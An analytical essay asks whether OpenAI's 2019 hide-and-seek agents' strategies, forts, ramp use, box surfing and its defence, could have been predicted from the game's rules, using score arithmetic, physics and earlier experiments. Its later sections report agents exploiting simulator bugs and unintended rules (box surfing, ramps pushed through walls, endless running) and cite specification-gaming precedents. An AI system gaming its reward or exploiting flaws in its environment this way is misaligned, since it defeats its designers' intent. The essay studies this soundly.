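Even an unfinished fort can raise the hiders' score. If a single box happens to block a seeker's view for ten more steps, the hiders gain 20 points. Two boxes may gain them more, so training can improve a fort gradually, without a complete one first having to appear by accident.

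Fort building is harder to learn with two or three hiders, because the team scores only when all of them are out of sight, so a box that hides just one earns nothing. Leibo and colleagues point out that useful complex behaviour very rarely arises by chance, and that the odds become exponentially worse when several agents have to find it together. An observer who expected a lone hider to build a fort might reasonably have been less sure about a team of three.

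A list of objects, rules and rewards also doesn't include how far an agent can drag a box in the 96 steps of the preparation phase. If it could drag one only about a metre, there would be no forts. An outside observer would have had to assume that the designers had made the phase long enough, but a designer could have checked by steering an agent by hand.

The main alternative to building a fort is for a hider to hold a box between itself and the seeker as a movable screen. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders did something like this in the first versions of the game, which had no boundary. They learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, staying hidden behind it, and they always won because they had a head start.

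The same two facts, that movable objects block sight and that hiders move first, led to a portable screen on an endless plane and a fort in an enclosed arena. The final rules would have given an observer some reason to expect the fort. The penalty for leaving the play area rules out running for ever, and up to three seekers can approach from different sides, which a single screen can't cover. A screen might still work against a single seeker, though.

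### Ramp use

Once hiders are inside a closed ring of locked boxes, an observer can work out the seekers' response largely by elimination. Seekers can't unlock the boxes or push through them, and a good fort has no gaps. The top is open, because agents push themselves only horizontally and can't lift a box to make a roof. But agents can't jump, and Quanta Magazine reports that the boxes were too high to get onto without a ramp, so seekers need a ramp to get in.

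The score shows how much the ramp is worth. Suppose that a seeker needs 40 of the scored steps (an illustrative figure) to bring a ramp to the fort and climb in, and then keeps a hider in view until the end. The hiders earn 40 points during those steps and lose 104 afterwards, so they finish with −64 instead of +144. Each seeker finishes with +64 instead of −144.

More generally, if the seeker gets in after *t* steps, each hider scores *t* − (144 − *t*) = 2*t* − 144. The teams break even at *t* = 72. A seeker who takes longer still loses but does better than one who never gets in. For example, if the seeker gets in after 130 steps, each hider scores 116 instead of 144.

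A seeker shut out of a perfect fort has no other way to earn points, so it loses nothing by trying the ramp, even if the attempt usually fails. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and takes 40 steps when it does, the seeker's average score is 64*p* − 144(1 − *p*) = 208*p* − 144. This is above zero only if the ramp works in more than about 69 per cent of games, but even a seeker who succeeds once in ten games averages about −123, which is better than −144.

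An observer could therefore be fairly confident that using ramps would increase the seekers' reward, but much less confident that seekers would ever discover how to use them. A seeker has to face a ramp at close range, grab it, drag it to the fort with the high end against the wall, let go, walk round to the low end and climb. It gets no reward for completing only part of this sequence, so against a perfect fort it scores −144 whether it drags the ramp most of the way or never moves.

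The random starting positions make seekers more likely to discover ramp use. In some games a ramp starts close to a wall, so a seeker can climb it just by bumping into it. After learning that, the seeker can benefit from moving a ramp that is slightly too far away, and then one that is further still. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes a training task that deliberately uses the same idea to teach a seeker ramp use in a small arena. The easy starting positions in that task are those with the ramp right next to the wall and the agents next to the ramp.

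An observer could have thought of this in 2019, but it would have supported only a guess. It shows that agents could get from random movement to ramp use, but not whether they would need a million games or a trillion.

The more recent, pretrained agents in *AgentGarten* came to use ramps quickly, without starting from random exploration. One seeker jumped from its ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. Someone who knew what ramps are for could presumably have predicted ramp use without any trial games. These agents are only a rough test of how much ordinary knowledge about ramps would reveal, though, because the model's training data may well have included accounts of OpenAI's experiment.

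### Ramp defence

An obvious way for hiders to stop seekers from dropping into their forts is to grab and lock the ramps during the preparation phase, as they do with boxes. The table shows how many points a hider earns per game with each combination of strategies. It keeps the illustrative 40 steps. It also assumes that hiders who run are in view half the time, and that hiders have time to secure the ramps and still finish a fort.

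| Hiders' strategy | Seekers only chase | Seekers chase, and fetch a ramp if they meet a fort |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Build a fort | +144 | −64 |
| Remove the ramps, then build a fort | +144 | +144 |

While seekers only chase, hiders gain nothing by removing the ramps and lose preparation time doing it. Once seekers fetch ramps, removing them gains hiders 208 points a game. A player who could see the whole table would choose the bottom row from the start. But the agents learned only from the opponents they were facing, so they had a reason to learn the plain fort first.

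Without the bottom row, hiders would have no way of dealing with ramps. Against seekers who use ramps, running would score 0 and a fort would score −64, so hiders would do better to give up building. Seekers would then have no forts to climb into and might forget how to use a ramp, at which point building forts would again be the better choice. The teams could repeat this cycle for a long time, much as learners do in rock-paper-scissors.

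Whether hiders would have reason to abandon a fort depends on how quickly seekers get in. If seekers needed more than 72 steps, a fort would still beat running. An outside observer didn't know the real figure. But the rules let hiders take the ramps away, so ramp defence was a good prediction of the type of strategy they would use, whatever the figure.

The exact form of the defence is much harder to predict. Hiders could drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there, take them into the fort, or lock each ramp where it stands and build somewhere else. All of these leave seekers without a ramp at the fort. Taking ramps inside saves a trip to the edge, but two ramps take up a lot of room. An observer would need to know the sizes and speeds to say which is quicker, and even then the agents might settle on whichever option they found first.

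The agents used more than one form of ramp defence. One picture in Quanta Magazine's article shows hiders with the ramps inside their fort, and another shows a ramp locked out of the seekers' way. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* used a small arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, and its agents went through the same four stages. In the last stage, hiders either moved the ramp into their room or pushed it far from the wall and locked it.

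The rules sometimes determine how hiders must defend against the ramp. In the arena where nobody could lock the ramp, seekers could always use it if it was left outside, so the hiders had to bring it in. An observer could have predicted this from the missing lock alone. Where hiders could lock the ramp, they could either bring it in or lock it outside, so the most precise prediction an observer could make with confidence was roughly that hiders would stop seekers from using the ramps.

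### What the reasoning leaves open

Leibo and colleagues distinguish between learning which strategy to choose and learning how to carry it out as a sequence of elementary actions, a distinction that fits these four phases well. An observer with the rules and some arithmetic can work out much of the choice of strategy in advance. But the learner may fail to carry the strategy out, and the rules provide little information about that.

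They argue that a changing opponent gets learners past this difficulty by pushing them into new situations, even though the learners never set out to explore. They call this exploration by exploitation. It helps explain why seekers would stop relying on the chase once hiders had forts, but not how seekers would find the ramp. Almost everything a seeker can do outside a sealed fort earns the same −144, so seekers can't learn from the score what to try instead.

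OpenAI's runs with small batches failed, so the scale of training also matters. One could therefore predict from the rules only that a learner will probably find these strategies if it is capable enough and trains for long enough.

The uncertainty also compounds with each step. Suppose an observer had given running and chasing a 95 per cent chance, forts an 80 per cent chance once hiders were running, ramp use a 70 per cent chance once there were forts, and ramp defence a 70 per cent chance once seekers were using ramps. The chance of all four would then be 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 37 per cent. So an observer who thought every step likely should still have expected the sequence to stop early or develop differently.

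### What earlier experiments suggested

By 2019 an outside observer could have drawn on earlier experiments as well as the rules. Researchers had been setting learning programs against each other in simulated worlds for 25 years, and their results give some idea of how often moves lead to countermoves.

Karl Sims published one of the best-known examples in 1994. As Reynolds describes it, Sims evolved the bodies and behaviour of artificial creatures, which competed in pairs to get closest to a cube that started between them and, if possible, surround it. Some creatures shoved their opponent away and some carried the cube off. Others covered the cube with their bodies so that the opponent couldn't reach it, which is similar to a hider locking a ramp.

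In several of Sims's runs, the lead changed many times as each side evolved counters to the other's strategies. In another run, one side found a good strategy early and the other never found a counter. Someone who had read this would have expected hiders and seekers to adapt to each other, but would also have known that this can stop as soon as one side finds a good strategy.

A closer precedent came from OpenAI. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained pairs of simulated bodies in MuJoCo, the physics engine later used for hide-and-seek. Igor Mordatch worked on both projects. The agents played four contests, including sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, and the winner received 1,000 points.

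In one contest, a humanoid had to get past a blocker. The blocker learned to raise its hand to stop the runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck. In a sumo match, one agent learned to charge and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. No rule or reward specified ducking or sidestepping. These results are good evidence that self-play in simulated physics can produce a strategy and then a counter to it, as in the first four phases.

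But other results in the same paper could have made a reader doubt that hide-and-seek would work. Bansal and colleagues found that agents almost never won by acting at random, because they couldn't walk. For roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, the researchers rewarded the agents for basics such as standing up and moving forward, a step they describe as crucial. Hide-and-seek had no similar reward for touching a box or a ramp.

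Kickers also failed to learn to kick when the researchers varied the positions of the ball and the players a lot from the start of training. They learned only when the variation began small and grew. OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena changed its layout in every game, so someone relying on this result might have predicted that hiders would never learn to build anything.

There was reason to expect hide-and-seek to be easier. Its agents move as soon as they apply a force, so they don't have to learn to walk, and they receive a reward on each of the 144 scored steps instead of once at the end. These differences make running and chasing very safe to predict. They are less help in predicting ramp use, since a seeker outside a good fort gets the same reward on every step until it succeeds.

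Bansal and colleagues also report that runs with different random starting conditions often produced somewhat different behaviour. An observer who knew this would have predicted moves and countermoves in hide-and-seek but been cautious about saying which ones. Hide-and-seek turned out to be more regular than this precedent suggested, with the same phases appearing in separate runs.

Leibo and colleagues' paper on autocurricula gave observers a general theory in March 2019, six months before OpenAI's results appeared. It lists Bansal and colleagues' sumo wrestlers among several earlier cases of self-play. Leibo and colleagues expect play in a game with only a few possible strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. They think self-play can keep producing new strategies in games that have an enormous number of them, such as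 chess and Go.

Hide-and-seek could be seen as either kind of game. An observer who considered only the boxes, ramps and locks would list the few strategies in the table above and find an equilibrium in the bottom row, where seekers cannot counter hiders who remove the ramps. That observer would expect learning to stop at ramp defence, as the OpenAI team did at one point. An observer who considered everything that solid bodies can do in a physics engine would have been less sure that the list was complete.

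The theory therefore supports a prediction that the teams would take turns adapting, and it explains why each new strategy would counter the last. An observer would still need the rules to predict forts or ramps, because the theory doesn't specify them.

### Was it surprising after Dota and StarCraft?

Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who worked at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, thought the results should not have been very surprising. He told Quanta Magazine that it was nice to know such a thing was possible, but asked, "does it surprise us after Dota and StarCraft?" He saw no groundbreaking methods in the work and was sceptical about its usefulness.

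Dota 2 and StarCraft II are complicated video games in which teams or armies fight each other. In April 2019 an OpenAI program beat a professional human team at Dota 2, and by October a DeepMind program ranked above 99.8 per cent of human StarCraft II players. According to *emergent tool use*, OpenAI's blog post about hide-and-seek, the team used the same training infrastructure and algorithms as for Dota, which supports Jaśkowski's point about methods.

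Mordatch replied that hide-and-seek was different. Quanta paraphrased him as saying that the game gave the agents room to grow, and that they taught themselves to make their own tools instead of just learning to win. He also found it hard to imagine an agent trained on Dota or Go leaving its game to solve real-world problems.

The two were partly arguing about different things, since Jaśkowski was mostly judging whether the work moved the field forward and Mordatch was defending its promise for practical tasks. Jaśkowski has a good case that this kind of result could have been predicted. After Dota, it was reasonable to expect that competition on a very large scale would lead agents to elaborate strategies in another game.

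Dota and StarCraft are less helpful for predicting which strategies would emerge. Millions of people had played those games, so observers already knew what good play looked like. OpenAI's arena had no human experts, so an observer impressed by the Dota result would have had to work out from the boxes and locks whether hiders would build forts or carry screens. Jaśkowski was also speaking after the hide-and-seek results came out, when forts and ramps were bound to look more obvious than before.

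Mordatch's remark about making tools fits the forts better than the ramps, because hiders assembled the forts from separate pieces. Danny Lange, a vice president at the video game company Unity Technologies, was impressed by the agents' use of tools and wondered whether such systems could one day invent a ladder. OpenAI had already put ramps in the arena, so the seekers didn't have to invent a climbing tool.

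## Could box surfing and the defence against it have been predicted?

Someone who knew exactly how agents move and grab things could have used a few lines of school physics to predict that box surfing was possible. An outside observer could have predicted it too, but only by guessing some details and thinking to ask the odd question of what happens if a seeker grabs the box it is standing on. Anyone who knew that seekers can surf could easily have predicted surf defence, but there is little reason to think of it without knowing that.

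### What a surfing seeker does

Baker and colleagues illustrate box surfing with a game in which a lone hider locks both ramps during the preparation phase, then shuts itself in behind two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker gets in as follows:

1. It grabs a loose square box and drags it next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It lets go of the box and climbs the ramp.
3. It moves from the ramp onto the top of the box.
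4. It grabs the box underneath it.
5. It drives the box across the floor to the edge of the fort.
6. It drops in beside the hider.

By the time seekers began box surfing, they had already learned to drag objects, climb ramps and drop into forts. The only new steps were grabbing the box while standing on it and moving it from there.

Seekers have a clear incentive to surf. A seeker shut out of a good fort scores −144. If surfing to the fort takes 60 of the 144 scored steps (an illustrative figure) and the seeker then keeps the hider in view, it loses 60 points and gains 84, finishing with +24. A seeker on a box can also see over walls as it moves, according to Quanta Magazine. It may therefore spot a hider and start earning points before it reaches the fort.

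### Why the box moves

A person standing on a crate and holding on tightly can't move it across a floor by pushing steadily with their feet. Their feet push the crate backwards exactly as hard as the crate pushes them forwards, and since neither can move without the other, the two forces cancel. People can, however, shuffle a chair along by jerking their weight about.

In hide-and-seek, the move action applies a horizontal force directly to the agent, as if someone outside the arena were pulling it on a rope. The agent doesn't push off the box it is standing on, so no opposite force acts on the box. Once the agent has grabbed the box, the two move as one object and the force moves both.

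The main thing holding them back is friction between the box and the floor. Let *F* be the force on the agent, *m* the agent's mass, *M* the mass of the box, *μ* the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The box carries the agent's weight as well as its own, so friction can resist with a force of up to *μ*(*m* + *M*)*g*. If *F* is larger than this, the agent and the box accelerate together at

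*a* = *F* / (*m* + *M*) − *μg*

Suppose, for illustration, that the seeker and the box each have a mass of 10 kilograms, *μ* is 0.2, *g* is 10 metres per second squared and *F* is 60 newtons. Friction can resist with at most 0.2 × 20 × 10 = 40 newtons. That leaves 20 newtons to move 20 kilograms, so the acceleration is 1 metre per second squared. Starting from rest, the seeker would travel 4.5 metres in three seconds, a quarter of the width of the 18-metre square that agents had to stay in.

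Surfing takes more force than dragging the same box from the floor, because the rider's weight adds to the friction. In the example, an agent on the floor has to overcome only about 20 newtons, ignoring its own friction. If agents could push with only 30 newtons, they could build forts but not surf. So an outside observer who assumed that agents could drag boxes couldn't be sure that they could also ride them. A designer could look up the masses and forces and calculate whether surfing was possible.

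### Locked ramps and boxes underneath

To surf, a seeker first has to get on top of a box, and by this phase the hiders have locked the ramps. A seeker can still climb a locked ramp, though Baker and colleagues describe the hiders as "seemingly removing the only tool" the seekers had. The lock only stops the ramp from moving. In the code that OpenAI released, it holds the object's joints, which normally let it slide and turn, at their current positions, so the ramp stays solid and keeps its slope. An outside observer could have worked out from the description of the lock that seekers could still use the ramps.

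It is harder to tell from the description that a seeker can grab the box it is standing on. Baker and colleagues write that agents can grab only objects that are in front of them and within a small radius, which many readers would take to rule out a box underneath the agent.

The grab radius does not prevent an agent from grabbing a box it is standing on. The code measures the distance in three dimensions from the agent's centre to the object's surface. Because the simulated agents are spheres, this distance is the same whether an agent is resting on top of a box or touching its side. Any radius that lets an agent grab a box it is touching from the side therefore also lets it grab the box from above. The grab action always takes the closest object, which is normally the box beneath the agent.

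The code that checks whether something is in an agent's field of view ignores height and compares positions as if on a floor plan. The field of view is 135 degrees wide, so an object counts as in front if its direction on the plan is within 67.5 degrees of the way the agent is facing. If a seeker stands near one edge of a box and faces across it, the centre of the box counts as in front, even though the box is beneath the seeker. Assuming that the game uses the same test for grabbing, a seeker standing off-centre and facing in a random direction would pass it 37.5 per cent of the time, and could turn round if it failed.

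When a seeker on top of a box grabs it, the code fixes the two together at their current distance and angle. It doesn't move the box in front of the seeker, so the seeker stays on top.

A programmer's comment in the field-of-view code is a small hint that the team wasn't thinking about agents on top of boxes. The code needs a special rule for an object whose horizontal position is exactly the same as the agent's. According to the comment, this happens only when an agent is looking at itself. That is true if everything stands on the floor, but an agent on a box could be directly above the box's centre. An exact match would almost never occur, so the comment is harmless, and the programmer may have ignored the case for that reason.

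### Who could have worked this out?

Box surfing was arguably foreseeable from two of the action rules. Agents move by applying a force to themselves, and grabbing binds an agent to the closest object. The published description contains no exception for an agent standing on something. OpenAI's one-sentence explanation of surfing, as Packt Hub reproduces it, relies only on these two rules.

There weren't many combinations to check, either. An agent can be on the floor, on a ramp or on a box. If we treat moving, grabbing and locking as simply on or off, there are eight combinations of actions for each place, or 24 in all. A designer could have gone through all of them, including "on a box, moving and grabbing", in an afternoon.

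Someone used to physics engines might also have guessed that the force moving an agent still works when the agent is off the ground. Applying a force directly to a body is a simple way to move it, and a programmer would have to add a condition to make that force depend on contact with the floor. The humanoids in Bansal and colleagues' earlier OpenAI experiment had to push off the ground with their legs, so they couldn't have propelled a box by steadily pushing on it from above. The hide-and-seek agents were moved by a direct force and didn't have to learn to walk, which made the game easier to learn, but the same force made surfing possible.

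However, the two rules are useful only to someone who thinks to combine them. In the first four phases, an observer could make sensible predictions by treating the boxes and ramps mostly like real ones, but that approach fails here. Someone who pictured a seeker riding a box might well have dismissed the idea at once, because people can't drive a crate by standing on it. The designers did not expect surfing either, even though they had access to the code.

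The list of 24 combinations also makes the problem look easier than it was, because it covers a single moment and surfing is useful only as part of a sequence. A designer who noticed that an agent could move while holding the box it was standing on would still have had to see how this was useful, and that a seeker could get onto the box by placing it beside a locked ramp.

An observer reasoning from ordinary physics could have come close to predicting box surfing. After ramp defence, the ramps are locked away from the fort, but the seekers often still have some loose boxes. One seeker could stand on a box while a teammate on the floor drags it. A team with enough boxes could also line them up between a ramp and the fort and walk across the tops. Either prediction would have been right about the general strategy, in which seekers use a locked ramp to get onto boxes and reach the fort. It would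 also have given the designers a reason to check what agents can do on top of a box.

Neither of these strategies became a phase. Nor did a variant that relies on the same quirk as surfing, in which a seeker climbs an unlocked ramp, grabs it and rides it to the fort. So this reasoning produces at least three plausible strategies that never became phases, along with the one that did. A list of four would still have been short enough for a designer to take seriously.

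An observer who had derived surfing could have been almost sure that it was possible, but should have been much less sure that the agents would learn it, and they took 380 million episodes to do so. When Baker and colleagues trained one agent on each side, with random rooms and walls, all six phases still appeared, so a seeker doesn't need a teammate to learn to surf. With one to three agents on each side but no walls, the agents got no further than ramp defence, although nothing in the published description suggests that the movement rule was different in those runs. One possible reason is that a fort in the open needs more boxes, which leaves fewer for the seekers to ride.

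The designers could therefore have identified box surfing as a possibility by checking the rules. An outside observer could have foreseen the general kind of strategy, but predicting box surfing itself would have required a lucky guess about what "in front" means, or taking the movement rule more literally than most readers would.

### The defence against surfing

To surf, a seeker needs a ramp it can climb and an unlocked box. Hiders can lock boxes, and a locked box can't be moved, so a seeker that grabs one only pins itself in place. Anyone who knows how surfing works can therefore see that locking the spare boxes stops it. Hiders had been locking boxes since they first built forts, so they didn't need a new skill.

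Hiders could also stop surfing by bringing both ramps into the fort, as they sometimes did in ramp defence, or by locking each ramp with its low end tight against a wall so that nobody could climb it. These options involve only two objects, while a game with nine boxes and a three-box fort leaves six spare boxes to lock. But a hider can lock a box where it stands. An observer might have hesitated between these defences, but any reasonable list would have included locking the boxes.

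Locking the spare boxes looks like a waste of preparation time unless seekers can surf, so an observer should have considered surf defence no more likely than surfing. If the observer had given surfing a 10 per cent chance, and surf defence an 80 per cent chance once seekers could surf, the overall chance of surf defence would have been 8 per cent.

An observer could also have predicted that hiders would struggle to lock every box and ramp in time. The largest games have nine boxes and two ramps, and the preparation phase lasts 96 steps. A lone hider would have fewer than nine steps for each object, including the time it takes to build the fort. Three hiders who divided the work perfectly would have about 26.

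Larger teams locked more boxes, but not in proportion to their size. Two hiders locked 25 per cent more than a single hider, and three locked 36 per cent more. Baker and colleagues take the increase as a sign that hiders divide the labour. That is reasonable, but the third hider added less than half as much as the second.

The number of boxes may explain part of this. In a game with only three boxes, one hider may be able to lock them all, leaving a teammate nothing to do. The locking rule may also make it harder for hiders to work together. The released code offers several rules, and only one matches the paper's description, in which any member of a team can undo the team's locks. Under that rule, a box unlocks if a hider close enough to lock it isn't choosing the lock action, so two hiders working side by side can undo each other's locks unless both choose to lock.

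Baker and colleagues think the shortage of time is also probably why hiders' average reward kept falling after surf defence appeared. A partly finished defence may help little, because a seeker needs only one loose box. If hiders locked each spare box 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would lock all of them in about 51 per cent of games with three spare boxes, but only about 26 per cent of games with six. The seekers may also have been getting better at surfing during that time, which would lower the hiders' reward even as their defence improved.

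An observer who correctly predicted surf defence would still have been wrong to conclude that the hiders would then start winning.

### Strategy or exploit?

Like OpenAI's blog post, the paper presents box surfing both as a strategy and as a flaw in the environment. Its closing discussion lists surfing as the first example of agents "exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", alongside hiders who ran away while shielding themselves with boxes. Baker and colleagues call such behaviours unwanted and want future research to find ways of preventing them. The TechCrunch report republished by the World Economic Forum (2019) takes the second view, describing surfing as the use of an unintended feature of the game world.

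The main reason to call surfing an exploit is that it wouldn't work outside the simulator. Baker and colleagues offer hide-and-seek as evidence that competition can lead to "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior". Building a shelter and moving a ramp fit that description, since people and robots can do both. Surfing doesn't, because it depends on a force that a robot doesn't have.

The physics engine correctly simulates what happens when a seeker surfs. Under Newton's laws, an outside force on an agent fixed to a box moves both of them once the force exceeds friction. A more precise calculation would give the same result. The unrealistic part is the rule the designers chose for how agents move.

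Other rules of the game are just as unrealistic. An agent can lock a box to the floor at a touch, and no opponent can then move it, however hard they push. Forts depend on this rule, yet Baker and colleagues don't list fort building among the exploits. So the difference between an exploit and a strategy here is the designers' intent rather than realism, since they meant agents to lock boxes but not to ride on them.

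Whether a strategy surprised the researchers doesn't distinguish the two either. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a game where hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and expected them to build a large fort around as much of it as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the two seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with long boxes. The researchers describe this as "completely surprising". The hiders used ordinary pushing rather than a strange way of moving, and the strategy worked because the seekers couldn't move yet.

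After hiders escaped the play area, the designers added a penalty for leaving it, but they left surfing in the published game. They may have considered surfing fair, particularly since hiders could counter it. They may also have kept it because it made the results more interesting, or because changing the movement rule would have meant retraining the agents.

Surfing is a strategy because it follows the rules and beats what the opponent is doing. It is also an exploit because it depends on a consequence of the rules that the designers didn't intend. Anyone predicting the agents' behaviour needs to look for both, since training rewards whatever works, whether or not the designers intended it.

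## Could the physics exploits have been predicted?

In 2019, anyone who knew the history of simulated agents could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would find some flaw to exploit, but predicting which one was much harder. Box surfing came from a movement rule that the designers had written and could have checked. Two other tricks came from the way the simulator calculates collisions, which a description of the rules doesn't cover. The remaining trick, running away from the arena, didn't depend on a physics error and was the easiest to predict.

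### What the agents did

OpenAI showed these behaviours in short videos. The captions, which Packt Hub reproduces, describe three besides box surfing:

- Endless running: hiders take a box and keep running with it, out of the play area.
- Ramp removal: hiders use the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area.
- Ramp launch: seekers run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and shoot upwards.

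Synced adds that in the second exploit, hiders learned to push a ramp against the walls at a corner, and the ramp went through and disappeared. Ramps could therefore pass through walls, although Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator ruled out impossible events such as agents walking through walls. Quanta may have been right about the agents.

OpenAI did not publish how often any of this happened, when in training it began, how many training runs it affected or which version of the arena the agents were in. The only hint is that endless running occurred "in rare cases", which could mean rare games or rare training runs. That phrase is also hard to reconcile with the account by Dharna and colleagues, in which hiders in the first versions of the game always won by running endlessly. Baker and colleagues plot three runs of the main experiment but don't say whether any of the three tricks appeared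 in them.

Ramp removal, at least, was probably unreliable in those runs. If hiders could have removed both ramps at will, seekers would have had no way onto a box, and the fifth phase would not have occurred. Either the trick seldom worked in the final arena or the team had already fixed the physics.

### Running away

Without a boundary, running away was a good strategy for hiders, and a designer could have shown this with a short calculation. Hiders have a head start of 96 steps, and although distance alone doesn't hide them, they can stay out of sight by keeping a box between themselves and their pursuers.

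Suppose a hider and a seeker start at the same spot, and the hider runs in a straight line for the whole game. Carrying the box slows it to a fraction *s* of the seeker's speed. The hider runs for 240 steps and the seeker for only 144, so the seeker never catches up if

240*s* ≥ 144, or *s* ≥ 0.6

A hider who can carry a box at 60 per cent of a seeker's speed is therefore safe until the game ends. The designers could have measured how fast hiders actually move with a box, and an outside observer could have guessed it might be fast enough. The strategy is less attractive for a team of two or three, because every hider has to stay hidden and one box may not cover them all. This may be one reason OpenAI rarely saw it.

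This happened because the designers wanted hiders to hide inside the arena but had not penalized them for leaving it. The boundary penalty corrects this. If it applies at every step, a perfectly hidden agent outside the boundary scores 1 − 10 = −9 per step, while a hider in plain view inside scores −1, so being seen inside is better than hiding outside. The penalty presumably applies at every step, because a single penalty of 10 would still leave a hider who ran away successfully with 134 points.

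The researchers added the penalty only after hiders had tried to leave. In the main arena, it applies to agents but not to objects, so hiders could push a ramp out through a wall without penalty. In the simpler arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking an object outside, but they don't explain the difference. Perhaps they had seen hiders throw the ramp out, which would have been especially useful in that arena because nobody could lock the ramp.

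Another of their experiments shows that a boundary penalty may change little when a strategy earns reward for other reasons. In the food-protection game, where hiders learned to trap the seekers in a corner, a hider lost a point for being too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. The trap appeared in every version of the game, after about 70 billion samples of experience with this penalty, half as many without it, and twice as many when it applied throughout the game. Without the penalty, one hider stayed in the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers away with a long box.

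### How MuJoCo calculates contact

The two ramp tricks have a different kind of cause. Real walls and ramps don't pass through each other because their materials push back, and a simulator has to calculate that push. In each short time step, it finds which bodies are touching, computes the forces between them and moves everything a little.

Many simulators treat contact as hard. Let *f* be the force pushing two touching surfaces apart and *v* the speed at which they are separating. Hard contact requires that

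*f* ≥ 0, *v* ≥ 0 and *f* × *v* = 0

With hard contacts, two surfaces either press on each other and stay together, or they separate and no force acts between them. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's current documentation explains that the engine drops this condition. Its contacts are soft, meaning that bodies may overlap slightly. While they overlap, a force pushes them apart, and it can keep pushing when they are already separating.

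To find the contact forces, the engine uses the equation

*Ma* + *c* = *τ* + *J*ᵀ*f*

Here *M* describes the inertia of the bodies and *a* their acceleration. *c* covers gravity and the effects of rotation, and *τ* covers the forces the agents apply. *J*ᵀ converts the contact forces *f* into their effect on each body's movement. All the contacts enter the same calculation, so the force at one can depend on what happens at another. The program usually solves this by repeatedly improving an estimate. For typical robot models, the MuJoCo developers find that ten rounds of one method come close enough for practical purposes, though they add that some problems are much harder.

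MuJoCo's developers chose soft contacts deliberately. With friction, the equations for hard contact belong to a class of problems with no known fast general solution, so many engines use poorly documented shortcuts. Real materials also give a little, particularly the soft parts that engineers put on robots. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes another simulator that copies MuJoCo's approach, which allows small violations of the constraints so that the simulation stays stable when the time steps are large.

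One of the documentation's examples is a harmless effect related to the ramp launch. If an object has sunk slightly into a soft surface, a sideways push makes it rise a little as it starts to slide.

### From soft contacts to vanishing ramps

OpenAI attributed ramp removal to the contact physics, and Synced reported that it happened at corners. Any further explanation, including the role of soft contacts, is inference.

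One plausible explanation is that a hider drives a ramp into a corner and keeps pushing, so that the ramp sinks further into the wall than the designers expected. Suppose the wall is 10 centimetres thick and the edge of the ramp has sunk 6 centimetres into it. The shortest way to separate the two is now 4 centimetres forwards, out of the far side. If the simulator separates them by the shortest route, the force that should keep the ramp in the arena pushes it out. A corner might make this more likely, because two walls push on the ramp from different directions at once. The team hasn't explained why the ramp then disappeared. It may have slid away across the empty plane or fallen through the floor.

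OpenAI's caption gives no cause for the ramp launch, but part of the explanation follows from the rules. Agents can push themselves only horizontally, so any upward movement has to come from contact with something else.

Some of that movement could be ordinary physics. An agent that reaches the top of a slope of angle *θ* at speed *v* rises another *v*² sin²*θ* / 2*g*. At 3 metres per second on a 30-degree slope, that is about 11 centimetres. OpenAI listed the launch as an exploit, so the seekers presumably went higher than an ordinary run-up would take them. If a seeker wedges a ramp against a wall and keeps driving into it, the seeker and ramp may overlap, and the force that separates them would push the seeker upwards and backwards off the sloping face. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require replaying the games and checking the contact forces.

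### What people already knew

By 2019, researchers had been watching simulated agents exploit bad physics for 25 years. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), published a year and a half before the hide-and-seek results, collects 32 stories of such exploits and other surprises, chosen from 90 submissions. The stories come from digital evolution, in which a program makes varied copies of candidate solutions and keeps those that score best. OpenAI used a different method, but both methods favour whatever raises the score, whether it is a clever solution or exploits a bug.

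One group of stories is about agents that exploited faults in software or hardware. Several are close to what happened in hide-and-seek:

- Karl Sims, whose 1994 creatures competed for a cube, also evolved creatures to jump. Some learned to knock the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.
- Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots shrank to a few cells, so that between steps their undersides sank into the ground. The simulator pushed them back up, and they used this free energy to vibrate their way across the floor.
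- In the video game *NERO*, players put up walls to teach robots to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots learned a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, thanks to a little-known bug in the game engine.

The soft robots are the best precedent for the mechanism suspected in the ramp tricks, because their energy came from a force that corrected an overlap. The *NERO* robots are the best precedent for the result, and anyone who had read about them had good reason to wonder whether seekers might get over a wall in a way the designers hadn't provided.

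Endless running has a loose precedent. In 1997, students in Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by placing a mark very far away, which made its opponents run out of memory and crash when they tried to expand their record of the board to include it. As with the hiders, the designers had put no limit on the playing area, and going very far was an advantage.

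Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of similar cases in April 2018. A copy of it, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes a creature from 2015 that was supposed to cling to a ceiling. Its score was its average height, and it found a bug that let it snap out of bounds. In a hockey game, a program called PlayFun avoided defeat by triggering a bug that made an opposing player vanish, which is similar to making a ramp vanish. In a 2018 case from one of OpenAI's own simulated environments, a robot arm that should have slid a block across a table moved the table instead.

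These stories also reached people outside the field. In February 2018, MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* reported that a program playing the arcade game *Q\*bert* had found a software bug and used it to collect points.

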